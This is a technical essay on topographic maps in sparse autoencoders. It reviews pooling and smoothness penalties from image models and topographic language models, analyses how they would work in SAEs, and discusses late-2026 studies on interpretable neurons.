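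Welling, Osindero and Hinton (2002), in *Learning Sparse Topographic Representations with Products of Student-t Distributions*, produced a similar map with a different kind of image model. They applied a heavy-tailed distribution to the combined outputs of adjacent filters, and orientation, stripe width and location then changed smoothly across the map. When the model in Osindero's thesis, *Contrastive Topographic Models*, learned which filters to pool, it grouped them by theme even without a grid. When the pools were instead fixed to overlapping neighbourhoods, the filters formed a map with singularities, points around which the preferred orientations turn as they do in the visual cortex.

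The nearest thing to a topographic SAE came in 2009 from Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and colleagues, in *Learning Invariant Features through Topographic Filter Maps*. They trained an encoder and a decoder together under a pooling penalty:

$$\lVert x - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_g \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} w_i z_i^2} + \alpha \lVert z - F(x) \rVert_2^2.$$

Here $D$ is the dictionary, the $w_i$ are Gaussian weights that are largest in the middle of each group, and $F(x) = G\tanh(Mx + b)$ is the encoder, where $G$ is a set of adjustable gains. For each training patch, an optimiser starts from the encoder's output and searches for the best code $z$. One gradient step then improves the dictionary and moves the encoder's output closer to that code. After training, the encoder computes codes without the optimiser.

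The example map has 400 filters on a 20 × 20 wrapped grid, trained on patches of 12 × 12 pixels. The groups are 6 × 6, and adjacent groups overlap by four cells. Most of the filters became edge detectors, with neighbours similar in position, orientation and scale, and the encoder's filters developed the same layout as the dictionary. Larger groups made the filters inside them more alike, and more overlap made the map smoother. A very large $\lambda$ produced filters resembling the averages of clusters of patches, and a very small one produced filters that looked random, but within a sensible range the exact settings made little difference.

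Kavukcuoglu and colleagues used the map to produce pooled outputs that change little when an image shifts or turns slightly. These outputs changed less than those of a version in which each group contained only one filter. In object recognition, the pooled outputs had similar accuracy to SIFT, a hand-designed image descriptor, on photographs and a lower error rate on handwritten digits (1.0 against 1.5 per cent). The comparisons with SIFT don't isolate the effect of the map, because SIFT differs from their system in many other ways.

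The group norm can also come from a probabilistic argument. Garrigues and Olshausen (2010), in *Group Sparse Coding with a Laplacian Scale Mixture Prior*, give each coefficient a Laplace distribution, which corresponds to an L1 penalty, but let the strength of the penalty vary from input to input. Coefficients in one group have a common strength, drawn from a Gamma distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. For a group of $n$ coefficients, Bayes' rule gives the expected strength

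$$\frac{a + n}{b + \sum_{j \in g} |z_j|}.$$

With $a = b = 1$ and nine coefficients, the strength is 10 in a silent group and 5 in a group whose activations add up to 1. As in the threshold calculation above, activity in a group reduces the penalty on further activity there. The motivation is also close to that of topographic ICA, since coefficients for natural images tend to grow and shrink together.

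*Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity* applied the penalty in the plain form given at the start, again with 400 elements and patches of 12 × 12 pixels. It used 100,000 patches and groups of 3 × 3 or 4 × 4 elements. Overlapping groups make the best code hard to compute, so the solver gives each group its own copy of its activations and gradually forces the copies to agree. Generic solvers are simpler, but Mairal and colleagues note that they can return small values instead of exact zeros. The maps resembled those of topographic ICA. A variant that used each group's largest activation instead of its Euclidean norm worked less well for this task. Mairal and colleagues show pictures of the grid but do not measure how much the layout worsened reconstruction or how useful it was.

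All of these models connect features to pixels through essentially linear filters. Keller and Welling (2021), in *Topographic VAEs learn Equivariant Capsules*, showed that deeper networks can learn a map too. A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes each input as a probability distribution over hidden variables. In theirs, each variable is a ratio,

$$t_i = \frac{z_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sum_{j \in N(i)} u_j^2}},$$

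where $N(i)$ is the variable's neighbourhood and $\mu$ is a learned offset. Neighbouring variables have many of the $u_j$ in common, so when these are small, all the variables in the area tend to be large. Keller and Welling used 5 × 5 neighbourhoods on a wrapped grid, with three-layer networks as encoder and decoder, and trained the model on handwritten digits. In a picture of the image that most activated each unit, the units were arranged by digit, slant and width. That is some evidence that pooling can organise more abstract properties than the direction of an edge.

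Their measurements come from a related model with several separate rings of units instead of a grid. They showed it sequences of simple shapes that moved, turned or grew, and tested whether the activity travelled around the rings in step. The topographic model departed much less from such steady travel than an ordinary VAE did (an error of 2,971 against 6,934), but Keller and Welling explain that this score can be good merely because the code is locally smooth. On a stricter score, the correlation between the movement of the activity and that of the shape, the topographic model was no better (0.17 against 0.18 for horizontal movement). Pooling alone made the code smooth, but the correlation reached 1.0 only after they had also linked each position to the next position at the next time step, over a long enough stretch of the sequence.

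### From image patches to a modern SAE

The penalty is easy to add to an SAE. One squares the activations, sums them over every 3 × 3 neighbourhood, takes the square root of each sum and adds up the results. Keller and Welling computed the neighbourhood sums as an ordinary image convolution with wrapped edges. A dictionary of 16,384 features fits on a 128 × 128 grid, and one with 16.8 million features fits on a 4,096 × 4,096 grid. It is less clear whether the penalty would have the same effect in an SAE.

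SAE activations are never negative, whereas the components in topographic ICA take both signs. The formula for $T$ can stay the same, but the statistics of the activations are different. A single ICA component can represent a pattern and its opposite. An SAE needs two features for this, like $d_1$ and $d_4 = -d_1$ in the toy dictionary, and since the two would rarely be active together, the penalty does not favour placing them near each other. Non-negative features that are active together will also usually have correlated activations, as well as correlated energies. *Correlated topographic analysis* (Sasaki, Gutmann and colleagues, 2013) may therefore offer a better statistical model, because it assumes that nearby components have both linear and energy correlations.

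The encoder makes a larger difference. In the image dictionaries, an optimiser finds the code for each patch, so an active feature lowers the threshold of its neighbours on that same patch. An SAE's encoder computes every feature separately, and its thresholds don't depend on which other features are active. The penalty can then act only through the gradient, which for an active feature is

$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial z_i} = \sum_{g \ni i} \frac{z_i}{\lVert z_g \rVert_2}.$$

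For an isolated feature this is 9. For a feature with activation 1, it falls to about 7.2 beside a neighbour with activation 1, and to about 4.2 beside a neighbour with activation 5. An inactive feature receives no gradient, because ReLU is flat below zero, so the penalty could not switch a feature on as described earlier. It would push activations down everywhere, but less where neighbours are active. A feature would gradually stop responding to inputs that leave its neighbours inactive, and keep responding to those that activate them too. The map might still form, though probably more slowly and with more dependence on the starting weights. One could avoid the problem by optimising the codes during training and teaching the encoder to predict them, as Kavukcuoglu and colleagues did, but this would add an inner optimisation to every training step.

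The size of the dictionary creates a more serious problem, duplication. Suppose a feature with activation 1 gets an exact copy beside it, and each now has activation 0.5. The reconstruction and the L1 penalty stay the same, but the pooling penalty falls from 9 to $6\sqrt{0.5} + 3 \approx 7.2$. With nine copies in a 3 × 3 block it falls to about 4.8. The pooling penalty therefore rewards the redundancy that some people hope a map will reduce. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues observe the same tendency in their images, where the penalty is lower for many small activations within a group than for a few large ones. The only thing that discourages copies is that each takes up a place another feature could have used. That loss matters in a map of 400 filters, but it may be very small in a dictionary with millions of features, many of them dead.

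Something similar applies to concepts that vary continuously. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* found that splitting one such concept among many features can slightly lower an ordinary SAE's loss. If those features are grid neighbours and are sometimes active together, the pooling penalty makes this reduction larger.

In large dictionaries, active features may also be too thinly spread to interact. If 80 of 16,384 features are active at random positions, each has only about a 4 per cent chance of having another active feature among its eight grid neighbours. Early in training, the pooling penalty would then behave almost like L1. In experiments with topographic ICA on artificial data with a known order, groups that were too small produced only a patchy local order, while groups somewhat larger than the true ones improved the result. This suggests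 starting with large groups and shrinking them as the map takes shape.

Even a penalty that worked perfectly would group features by co-activation on single tokens, so it would have all the weaknesses of that relation. Features can divide a structure into nearly separate pieces, which Bhalla and colleagues call shattering. These features rarely activate together, so placing them side by side barely reduces $T$. The weekdays may be an example.

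Bhalla and colleagues add that features active on nearly every input dominate raw co-activation. On a grid, such a feature would almost always lower the penalty for activating its neighbours, whatever they represent, so it would make sense to leave it out of the groups.

Keller and Welling's use of time suggests a way to bring the weekday features together. A group could include its features' activations on the last few dozen tokens as well as the current one. "Monday" and "Tuesday" would then count as active together whenever they appear in the same passage. As with the block counts in the Gemma study, this would also group them with anything else that tends to appear in the same documents.

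### A version for TopK

SAEs that use the TopK rule of Gao and colleagues have no sparsity penalty to replace, so their training has to impose a spatial layout in some other way.

The closest precursor is in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Sparseness-Enforcing Projections*, by Thom, Rapp and Palm. They take the dot product of the input with every dictionary element, replace each result by the average over its 3 × 3 neighbourhood on a wrapped grid, and then force the averaged vector to a fixed level of sparseness. The measure of sparseness, for a vector with $n$ entries, is

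$$\sigma(z) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert z \rVert_1 / \lVert z \rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1},$$

which is 0 when all entries are equal and 1 when only one is non-zero. To reach the target for a non-negative vector, the method subtracts the same number from every entry, sets negative results to zero and rescales the rest. So it keeps the largest entries, as TopK does, although their number can vary. With 256 elements and their target of 0.85, the level corresponds to about 11 equally active elements.

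Trained on whitened image patches, the method produced a map that closely resembled those of topographic ICA and of Kavukcuoglu and colleagues. The map forms because averaging spreads each response over its surroundings, so the entries that survive form small blobs. For a given input, the learning rule moves every element in the same direction, by an amount proportional to its entry in the code, so elements in the same blob receive similar updates. Kohonen's map works in much the same way, except that it updates one neighbourhood at a time and this method updates several. Thom and colleagues stress that plain averaging was enough, contrary to an earlier suggestion that a topographic map needs nonlinear pooling.

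*Self-Organising Stochastic Encoders* (2010) also spreads activity between neighbours, letting it leak at random from each unit to others in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. In a 30 × 30 array trained on a single texture image, this leakage was enough to arrange the units into something like an orientation map.

A small case shows what averaging would do in a TopK SAE. Put eight features on a ring, with the encoder outputs

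$$(0,\ 4,\ 0,\ 0,\ 3,\ 2,\ 0,\ 0).$$

Ordinary TopK with $k = 2$ keeps features 2 and 5. If each output is first averaged with its two neighbours, feature 2 scores 1.33, while features 5 and 6 both score 1.67, so TopK keeps 5 and 6. Feature 2 is dropped, despite being the strongest, because it has no active neighbours. Averaging also gives features 5 and 6 equal activations, although their original outputs were 3 and 2.

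The second problem is easy to solve by using the averages only to choose the features and keeping the original values for the reconstruction. The first is harder, because a feature for a rare concept may well have no active neighbours and would lose its place to weaker features that do. Adding a small fraction of the neighbours' average to each output, instead of replacing the output, would reduce this effect. All of these variants are untested.

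When Thom and colleagues also restricted the shape of the dictionary elements, the topographic version had blurrier elements than the unordered one. They attribute this to the layout leaving the dictionary less freedom. They used the ordinary version, without the averaging step, to test how well the dictionaries reproduce whole images, so those tests don't measure how much accuracy is lost by using the map.

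Another possibility is to keep TopK unchanged and add $T$ to the loss. With $k$ fixed, duplicates become less attractive because each copy uses one of the $k$ places. But $T$ also shrinks the activations, which is the bias that Gao and colleagues wanted to remove. Dividing $T$ by the L1 norm would avoid this, since the ratio stays the same when all activations scale together. The ratio is 9 for two distant features with equal activations and about 7.2 for two adjacent ones, so it still favours a compact arrangement.

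Full averaging, as Thom and colleagues use it, can help dead features start learning, an advantage that the gentler variants would partly lose. Thom and colleagues warn that some elements may never be updated at high sparseness, and they added random noise to the codes early in training to prevent this. Dead features in an SAE are the same problem on a larger scale. If the averages also serve as activations, a dead feature next to a frequently active one receives part of its neighbour's activity and starts to learn from the same inputs. If the averages are used only to select features, a dead feature may be selected, but its activation is still zero, so its decoder direction learns nothing.

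## What happens when neighbours are made to have similar weights or responses?

A pooling penalty is lower when the features that are active together are neighbours. A smoothness penalty instead grows with the difference between neighbours' weights or between their responses to the same inputs. Almost all the evidence on smoothness comes from whole networks, where the grid holds the network's own units rather than SAE features. Nobody appears to have put a smoothness penalty inside an SAE, so its effects there have to be calculated.

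### Two ways to make neighbours alike

TopoLoss, the method of Deb and colleagues, acts on weights. It lays out the output units of a layer on a sheet that is as close to square as possible. Each unit has one incoming weight per input, so the layer becomes a stack of maps, and each map shows how strongly one input drives every unit on the sheet. Blurring shrinks a map by a factor of three in both directions and stretches it back to full size. If $C_k$ is one of $N$ maps and $C_k'$ its blurred copy, the loss is

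$$L_{\mathrm{topo}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{C_k \cdot C_k'}{\lVert C_k \rVert\,\lVert C_k' \rVert},$$

and training minimises the ordinary task loss plus $\tau L_{\mathrm{topo}}$. A larger $\tau$ gives a smoother sheet.

A strip of six units has weights $(1, 1, 1, -1, -1, -1)$ from one input. If blurring replaces the first three weights with their average and the last three with theirs, the strip stays the same, so its cosine similarity to the blurred copy is 1. The same weights in alternating order, $(1, -1, 1, -1, 1, -1)$, blur to $\tfrac13(1, 1, 1, -1, -1, -1)$, and the cosine similarity is only 1/3. Multiplying all the weights by a positive constant changes neither similarity, so shrinking them all by the same factor can't lower the loss. By contrast, halving every weight cuts a penalty on squared differences between neighbours to a quarter.

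TopoLM, the language model of Rathi and colleagues, has a loss that acts on responses. For each pair of units in a layer, it takes the correlation of their activations over a batch of text and the inverse of their distance on the grid. If $\mathbf{r}$ lists the correlations and $\mathbf{d}$ the inverse distances, the spatial loss of the layer is

$$SL = \tfrac12\big(1 - \mathrm{corr}(\mathbf{r}, \mathbf{d})\big).$$

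For three units in a row, the inverse distances are 1 for the two adjacent pairs and 0.5 for the outer pair. Response correlations of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 give the best possible loss, 0, and correlations of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 give the worst, 1. But correlations of 0.08, 0.08 and 0.02 also give 0. The loss is lowest when similarity falls off with distance in the right proportion, even if the similarities are small, so neighbours don't have to respond identically.

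TopoLM is about the size of GPT-2 Small, with 12 transformer blocks and 784 units per grid (28 × 28). To save computation, Rathi and colleagues evaluate the loss in five randomly chosen neighbourhoods per layer. They also shuffle the units' positions separately for each layer. Without the shuffling, the model learned a shortcut, passing the same spatial pattern from layer to layer.

A third approach builds the layout into the connections. In *Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2025), each key unit in an attention layer interacts with a pool of nearby query units, and each output unit receives input only from units near it on the grid.

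### What the networks gained and lost

The clearest comparisons of task performance come from the language models, where each topographic model has a control with the same architecture but no layout.

| Model | Measure | With layout | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopoLM | Validation loss (lower is better) | 3.075 | 2.966 |
| TopoLM | BLiMP, a test of grammar | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| TopoLM | GLUE, a set of language tasks | 0.68 | 0.65 |
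| Topoformer | GLUE (scored out of 100) | 75.3 | 76.9 |

TopoLM's higher validation loss corresponds to about 12 per cent more uncertainty about the next token, measured as an effective number of equally likely options. Rathi and colleagues suggest that TopoLM did better on GLUE because the spatial loss prevented overfitting during fine-tuning. But they trained only one model of each kind, so a difference of three points could also be chance. Topoformer's design allows only one attention head per layer, a disadvantage that does not show up in the comparison with its control. An ordinary model with several heads scored 78.1.

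Deb and colleagues trained two language models of about 125 million parameters, one on Wikipedia and one on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. With TopoLoss, the first did about as well on BLiMP as its control, and the second came close. In image recognition, the loss of accuracy depended heavily on $\tau$. One version of ResNet-18, a standard image network, lost 3 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for an earlier topographic network with a similar layout. At the strongest setting, the loss was 25 per cent.

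In return, the networks became simpler in a measurable way. Deb and colleagues computed the effective dimensionality of each network's activations,

$$\frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal axis. Three axes with equal variance give 3. If the variances are 4, 1 and 1, the result is 2, because one axis dominates. Smoother networks had lower dimensionality, in both vision and language, whereas accuracy had no significant relation to it. This suggests that the layout itself compressed the activations, and that the compression was not just a symptom of a worse model.

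The smoother networks were also more robust when Deb and colleagues set small weights to zero. When the layout was strong, the researchers could shrink the Wikipedia model's topographic sheets by 80 per cent with little loss of performance, which reduced the whole model from 125.6 to 102.3 million parameters. This works because a unit on a smooth sheet is nearly interchangeable with its neighbours. Such similarity helps when compressing a network, but in a dictionary of features it means that neighbours are duplicates.

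In *Beyond topography* (2026), Truong and Hasson compared penalties on weights and on responses, and found that they have different effects. They put an 11 × 11 grid just before the output of small image classifiers and trained ten networks for each of six penalty strengths. One penalty was the average distance between neighbours' incoming weights. The other was $1 - r$, where $r$ is the correlation between neighbours' responses. On photographs of ten kinds of object, accuracy fell by up to 2 per cent, and it fell more with the weight penalty. On handwritten digits, mild penalties of either kind slightly improved accuracy.

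Similar weights protected the networks against noise in the connections to the output. On the digits, such noise reduced accuracy by at most 5 per cent with the weight penalty and by up to 20 per cent with the response penalty. Similar responses tended to give more protection against noisy images. Units that responded alike lay closer together on the map with the weight penalty than with the response penalty.

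At high strength, the response penalty made units all over the grid highly correlated, so a unit's position on the map carried hardly any information. The formula permits this because $1 - r$ is lowest when every unit responds the same way. TopoLM's loss does not reward that outcome, because it requires similarity to fall with distance. But Truong and Hasson point out that such a loss produces localised clusters by design, so finding them afterwards is not a discovery.

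Both penalties also made units active on more inputs than in the control networks. This is relevant to SAEs because smoothness reduced sparsity even in networks that had no sparsity term.

### What kinds of text cluster appear?

Rathi and colleagues looked for regions of TopoLM that respond more strongly to verbs than to nouns, or the reverse. They measured clustering with Moran's $I$, which is near 0 when values are scattered at random over a grid and approaches 1 when neighbours have almost the same value. TopoLM scored 0.48 and its control 0.11. The clusters depended on meaning as well as grammar. In a second set of words, the verb–noun map scored 0.80 for concrete words but only 0.23 for abstract ones. The control showed no such difference. TopoLM also developed regions that respond more strongly to real sentences than to strings of nonsense words.

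Some of the published figures are higher because Rathi and colleagues also blurred the activations to imitate a brain scanner, which pools many neurons in each measurement. Blurring raised TopoLM's verb–noun score from 0.48 to 0.81, but it also raised the control's from 0.11 to 0.60. Smoothing a feature map before judging it will therefore make even a random layout appear clustered.

A high Moran's $I$ does not guarantee an informative map, either. Before blurring, Topoformer scored 0.66 on the same verb–noun test, higher than TopoLM. But only about 11 per cent of its units distinguished verbs from nouns at a statistically significant level, so most of the smooth pattern consisted of differences too weak to be significant. Binhuraib and colleagues had more success with whole sentences, finding clear regions for animate versus inanimate, concrete versus abstract, and visual versus motor content.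 Grammatical contrasts, such as correct versus incorrect subject–verb agreement, gave only weak patterns.

Deb and colleagues found that units in their Wikipedia model clustered by how strongly they responded to words at different distances back in the text, not by topic. The researchers swapped words in the input and measured how the effect on each unit faded with distance. Some regions contained units with short memories, whose sensitivity fell exponentially. Others contained units with longer memories, and a third kind of region fitted neither description. If SAE features formed a similar map, a region might contain features that depend on similar lengths of preceding text. This similarity would be hard to recognise by reading examples of what activates them.

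### Ordinary SAEs on a topographic network

Ranka and colleagues asked whether a network trained with a layout is easier to interpret. They trained nine small vision transformers on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, with a smoothness penalty on the output weights of the attention layers in all 12 blocks. They used three penalty strengths, $\alpha = 0$, 0.1 and 1, with three random seeds for each. They then fitted one SAE to the layer 6 activations of each network. Because the layout was on the network rather than the SAE, the results don't show what a map of SAE features would look like.

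(They name the penalty TopoLoss but write it as the sum of squared weight differences between neighbours, $\alpha \sum \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert^2$, rather than the cosine form of Deb and colleagues. In a smaller network they also trained, the weights grew more than threefold at $\alpha = 1$. That is odd for a penalty that smaller weights would reduce, so it isn't certain which formula the code used.)

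At $\alpha = 1$, the SAEs had an average L0 of about 1,134, against 1,274 for the networks without a layout, a reduction of 11 per cent. The share of dead features, which Ranka and colleagues define as features active on fewer than 0.1 per cent of tokens (here, image patches), rose from 0.2 to 3.8 per cent. They interpret both changes as signs of a sparser and more specialised representation. At $\alpha = 0.1$, neither change appeared reliably.

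Both numbers are hard to interpret. The paper describes the SAE as a TopK model with 2,048 features and $k = 32$, which would fix L0 at 32, but the reported L0 fell from 1,274 to 1,134. A follow-up analysis in the appendix used 1,536 features and an L1 penalty and gave similar L0 values, so the main results probably come from an SAE of that type. With either dictionary size, more than half of all features were active on the average token. An SAE this dense has barely begun to separate concepts, and the decrease in L0 is small enough to leave it dense. More dead features could equally mean wasted capacity.

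A simpler explanation is that the SAE had less to represent. Ranka and colleagues report that the number of principal axes needed to cover 95 per cent of the variance fell from about 167 to 142 at $\alpha = 1$. This matches the compression Deb and colleagues found. Activations with fewer dimensions may need fewer features.

Ranka and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy is another confound. It fell from 61.2 to 59.6 per cent at $\alpha = 1$, and across the nine networks accuracy alone accounted for 72 per cent of the variance in L0. Two of the three strongly topographic networks had a lower L0 than expected from their accuracy, and the third had a higher one. They also note that at $\alpha = 0.1$ L0 rose slightly while the number of principal axes fell, so L0 does not simply track dimensionality. They conclude that only a comparison between networks of equal accuracy would settle the question.

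Their main result concerns the network's own units. For each of 20 classes, they took the 16 units that the class activated most. They copied those units' activations from an image of the class into the processing of a different image, and measured how much the network's output scores changed. At $\alpha = 1$, this change was 2.79 times the change from copying 16 random units, so they describe these "topographic clusters" as 2.79 times more causally sufficient than random sets. But the ratio was already 1.68 in networks trained without a layout, because strongly activated units matter more than random ones in any network. The penalty therefore raised the ratio by 66 per cent.

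The sets were also barely clustered in space. Ranka and colleagues chose the units by activation and checked their positions afterwards. On a sheet of 16 × 24 units, the average distance between members was 9.95 at $\alpha = 1$, compared with 10.60 without the penalty and 10.62 for random sets, so the units were only about 6 per cent closer together than those in random sets. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the ratio had already risen to 2.27, although the units were not significantly closer together than in the control. The penalty may well have concentrated influence in fewer units, but most of that effect seems to have little to do with their positions.

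Whether the rise is statistically significant also depends on what counts as a repetition. It is highly significant ($p < 0.0001$) when 20 classes and three seeds are treated as 60 separate cases, but not when each seed is reduced to one average ($p = 0.082$), though a test on three seeds has very little power. In the smaller network, which had four layers and a single seed per setting, the ratio at $\alpha = 1$ was 1.12, slightly below its control's 1.19.

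Individual units did not become easier to interpret. Ranka and colleagues scored each unit by how unevenly it activated across classes, from 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes to 1 for one that responds to a single class. The average was 0.234 without a layout and 0.236 with the strongest one. SAE features scored only 0.021 and 0.026, respectively, and none reached 0.3. Object classes are a coarse measure of interpretability, since a feature that detects fur or wheels would score badly even if its meaning were clear. Still, the study does not support the idea that a smoother network yields more interpretable SAE features.

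### Smoothness against coverage in an SAE

Suppose someone added a smoothness penalty to the decoder of an SAE, such as the sum of $1 - \cos(d_i, d_j)$ over all pairs of grid neighbours. No experiment shows what would happen, so what follows is analysis.

An SAE can reconstruct varied activations only if its decoder directions cover the space well. A direction of length 1 that has cosine $c$ with its neighbour has a part of length $c$ along the neighbour and a part of length $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$ at right angles to it. Only the second part adds to what the neighbour already covers, and when $c = 0.9$ its length is $\sqrt{1 - 0.81} \approx 0.44$.

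With eight neighbours, an even smaller part of each direction is new, in the sense that no combination of its neighbours can produce it. If cosine similarity falls by the same factor $c$ with each horizontal or vertical step, diagonal neighbours have cosine $c^2$, and the new part has length $(1 - c^2)/(1 + c^2)$.

| Cosine between adjacent features | New relative to one neighbour | New relative to all eight |
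|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.10 |

Non-negative activations make the overlap more damaging. Let $n$ be a neighbour's direction and $u$ a concept at right angles to it, and suppose that the penalty has forced the concept's feature to be $d = 0.9\,n + 0.44\,u$. For an input equal to $u$, the feature's best activation on its own is 0.44, which leaves 81 per cent of the squared error. An exact reconstruction would be $2.29\,d - 2.06\,n$, but an SAE feature can't have a negative activation. The SAE would need another feature along $-n$, and the L1 penalty for the pair would be about 4.4, instead of 1 for a single feature along $u$.

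The conflict is much milder for concepts that vary continuously. If 12 months lie evenly on a circle, adjacent months are 30 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.87, so a strip of grid positions could hold them with hardly any distortion. Most features probably don't vary this way. A feature for legal contracts may have related features but no smooth path to the feature in the next grid position, and on a full grid that position can't be left empty. The SAE would have to make the features at such boundaries more alike, or insert intermediate features that represent nothing in particular.

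A weak penalty might avoid most of this. In 1,000 dimensions, the cosines of unrelated directions have a spread of about 0.03, so adjacent features with a cosine of 0.3 would stand out while keeping 83 per cent of their length independent of their neighbours. The penalty could stop applying to a pair once its cosine reaches 0.3. A loss like TopoLM's, applied to decoder cosines instead of responses, would also avoid pushing neighbours towards a cosine of 1. But this loss would be just as low if the cosines were around 0.02 and fell neatly with distance, and such a map would be useless to a reader.

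TopoLoss smooths incoming weights, which in an SAE belong to the encoder. Two features with nearly the same encoder weights and thresholds are active on nearly the same inputs. Under TopK they would take two of the $k$ places for one concept, and under L1 they would raise L0. Truong and Hasson observed this conflict with sparsity, and it would be worse in an SAE because sparsity is a central aim of its training. Smoothing only the decoder seems safer because the encoder can still respond differently for each neighbour, although it then has to select between features whose outputs are nearly the same.

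Penalties on responses also have a practical problem. The units in TopoLM are active most of the time, so a single batch gives good estimates of their correlations. SAE features are active too rarely for this. In one of TopoLM's batches of 49,152 tokens, two independent features that are each active on 0.5 per cent of tokens would each activate about 246 times and coincide about once. A feature that is active once in 100,000 tokens would usually not activate in the batch at all, so its correlation with any other feature would be undefined. An SAE would need running averages over many batches, and even those would give poor estimates for the rarest features.

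### Would it be better to arrange the neurons?

SAEs are popular because many researchers believe single neurons are too muddled to study. Several results from late 2026 weaken that belief for neurons in the narrow sense of hidden units in a transformer's feed-forward blocks. They also weaken the case for building a map from SAE features.

Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, and about 7 per cent have two related ones. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing of functions to neurons that branch out during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the percentage depends on how one treats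 weak activations and what counts as one function.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea in ways that depend less on such judgements. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of many expert sub-networks. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations at each step raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages where that neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The study still found some neurons with truly unrelated roles.

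In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic studied what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote one of the Gospels. Judged by its inputs, the neuron mixes two topics, but its output is the same in both cases. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Part 2*, they report that neurons chosen by an AI agent or a simple similarity search steer a model about as well as trained methods, but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

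Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a second worry, that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture.

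The most relevant criticism for a map concerns sparsity. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of a 2.9 per cent rise in loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, though these made up a smaller share of the total. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the count rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 neurons per token, while the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. A map of the largest model's neurons would therefore have around a fifth of its positions active at any moment, against 1 per cent or less for typical SAEs. This comparison is rough, because replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction also raises the loss. Every position would also need two labels, one for each pole.

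Neurons still have advantages over SAE features. The network computes with them directly, so a map of them contains no reconstruction error, and nobody has to choose a dictionary size. Their order is as arbitrary as that of SAE features, so one could rearrange the hidden units of a trained feed-forward block, together with their weights, without changing its output. Training a model with a layout, however, changes the model itself, with the drawbacks shown in the table above. It also cannot be done for a model that is already trained, whereas an SAE with a layout can be added without changing the model.

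Of the topographic networks discussed here, only the language models of Deb and colleagues arrange the kind of hidden units that the Goodfire and Anthropic studies found legible. TopoLM and the networks of Ranka and colleagues arrange the outputs of whole layers, to which those findings don't apply. The legible neurons also come from models trained without any layout. A smoothness penalty might make neurons less legible, since a neuron that must resemble its neighbours has less freedom to specialise. The late-2026 results are therefore a good reason to try a post-hoc layout of neurons before building a topographic SAE, but not yet a reason to train networks with TopoLoss. To test whether neurons stay legible when trained with a layout, someone could run the description tests of Tigges and colleagues on two language models that differ only in whether their feed-forward neurons were trained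 on a sheet.

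## What do neighbouring features have in common?

A layout can only group features that are already related, and SAE features can be related in several ways. Two features may be near-duplicates, or one may be a narrower version of the other. They may cover adjacent ranges of a continuous quantity such as temperature, or sibling concepts such as two nationalities. Or they may have nothing in common except that they occur in the same texts. These relations differ in how similar the decoder directions are and how often the features are active together, so each penalty should favour some relations over others.

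### What a given cosine looks like

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared SAEs of different sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. In one comparison, the SAEs had 768 and 1,536 features. For each feature in the larger SAE, they found the closest decoder direction in the smaller one. They then added the feature to the smaller SAE and measured how the reconstruction error changed. The error fell if the feature contributed something new and rose if the SAE was now representing the same information twice.

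Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, give examples from this work:

| Decoder cosine | The two features |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | Both respond to the word "with" and promote similar next tokens |
| 0.73 | A feature and a copy with a retrained decoder direction, which promotes largely the same tokens |
| 0.35 | "make sure" and "suggest/note/report" |
| 0.30 | "make sure" and "surely/no doubt/probably" |
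| 0.30 | "make sure" and "protect/security/privacy" |

A cosine of 0.3 is well above chance, since the cosines of unrelated directions in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions have a spread of only about 0.04. But features this similar are only loosely related. The features closest to "make sure" each share a different aspect of it. Together they don't replace it, since on inputs where the "make sure" feature was active, the smaller SAE's error rose about twice as much as the larger one's. A smoothness penalty that stopped at a cosine of 0.3, as suggested in the previous section, would make grid neighbours about as similar as "make sure" and "surely".

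Bussmann and Leask used a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 to separate features that add new information from those that repeat it. When features were added one at a time, 628 of the 657 at or below the threshold lowered the error, and 598 of the 879 above it raised the error. Leask and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 for two Gemma Scope SAEs, so the same cosine similarity can mean different things in different dictionaries.

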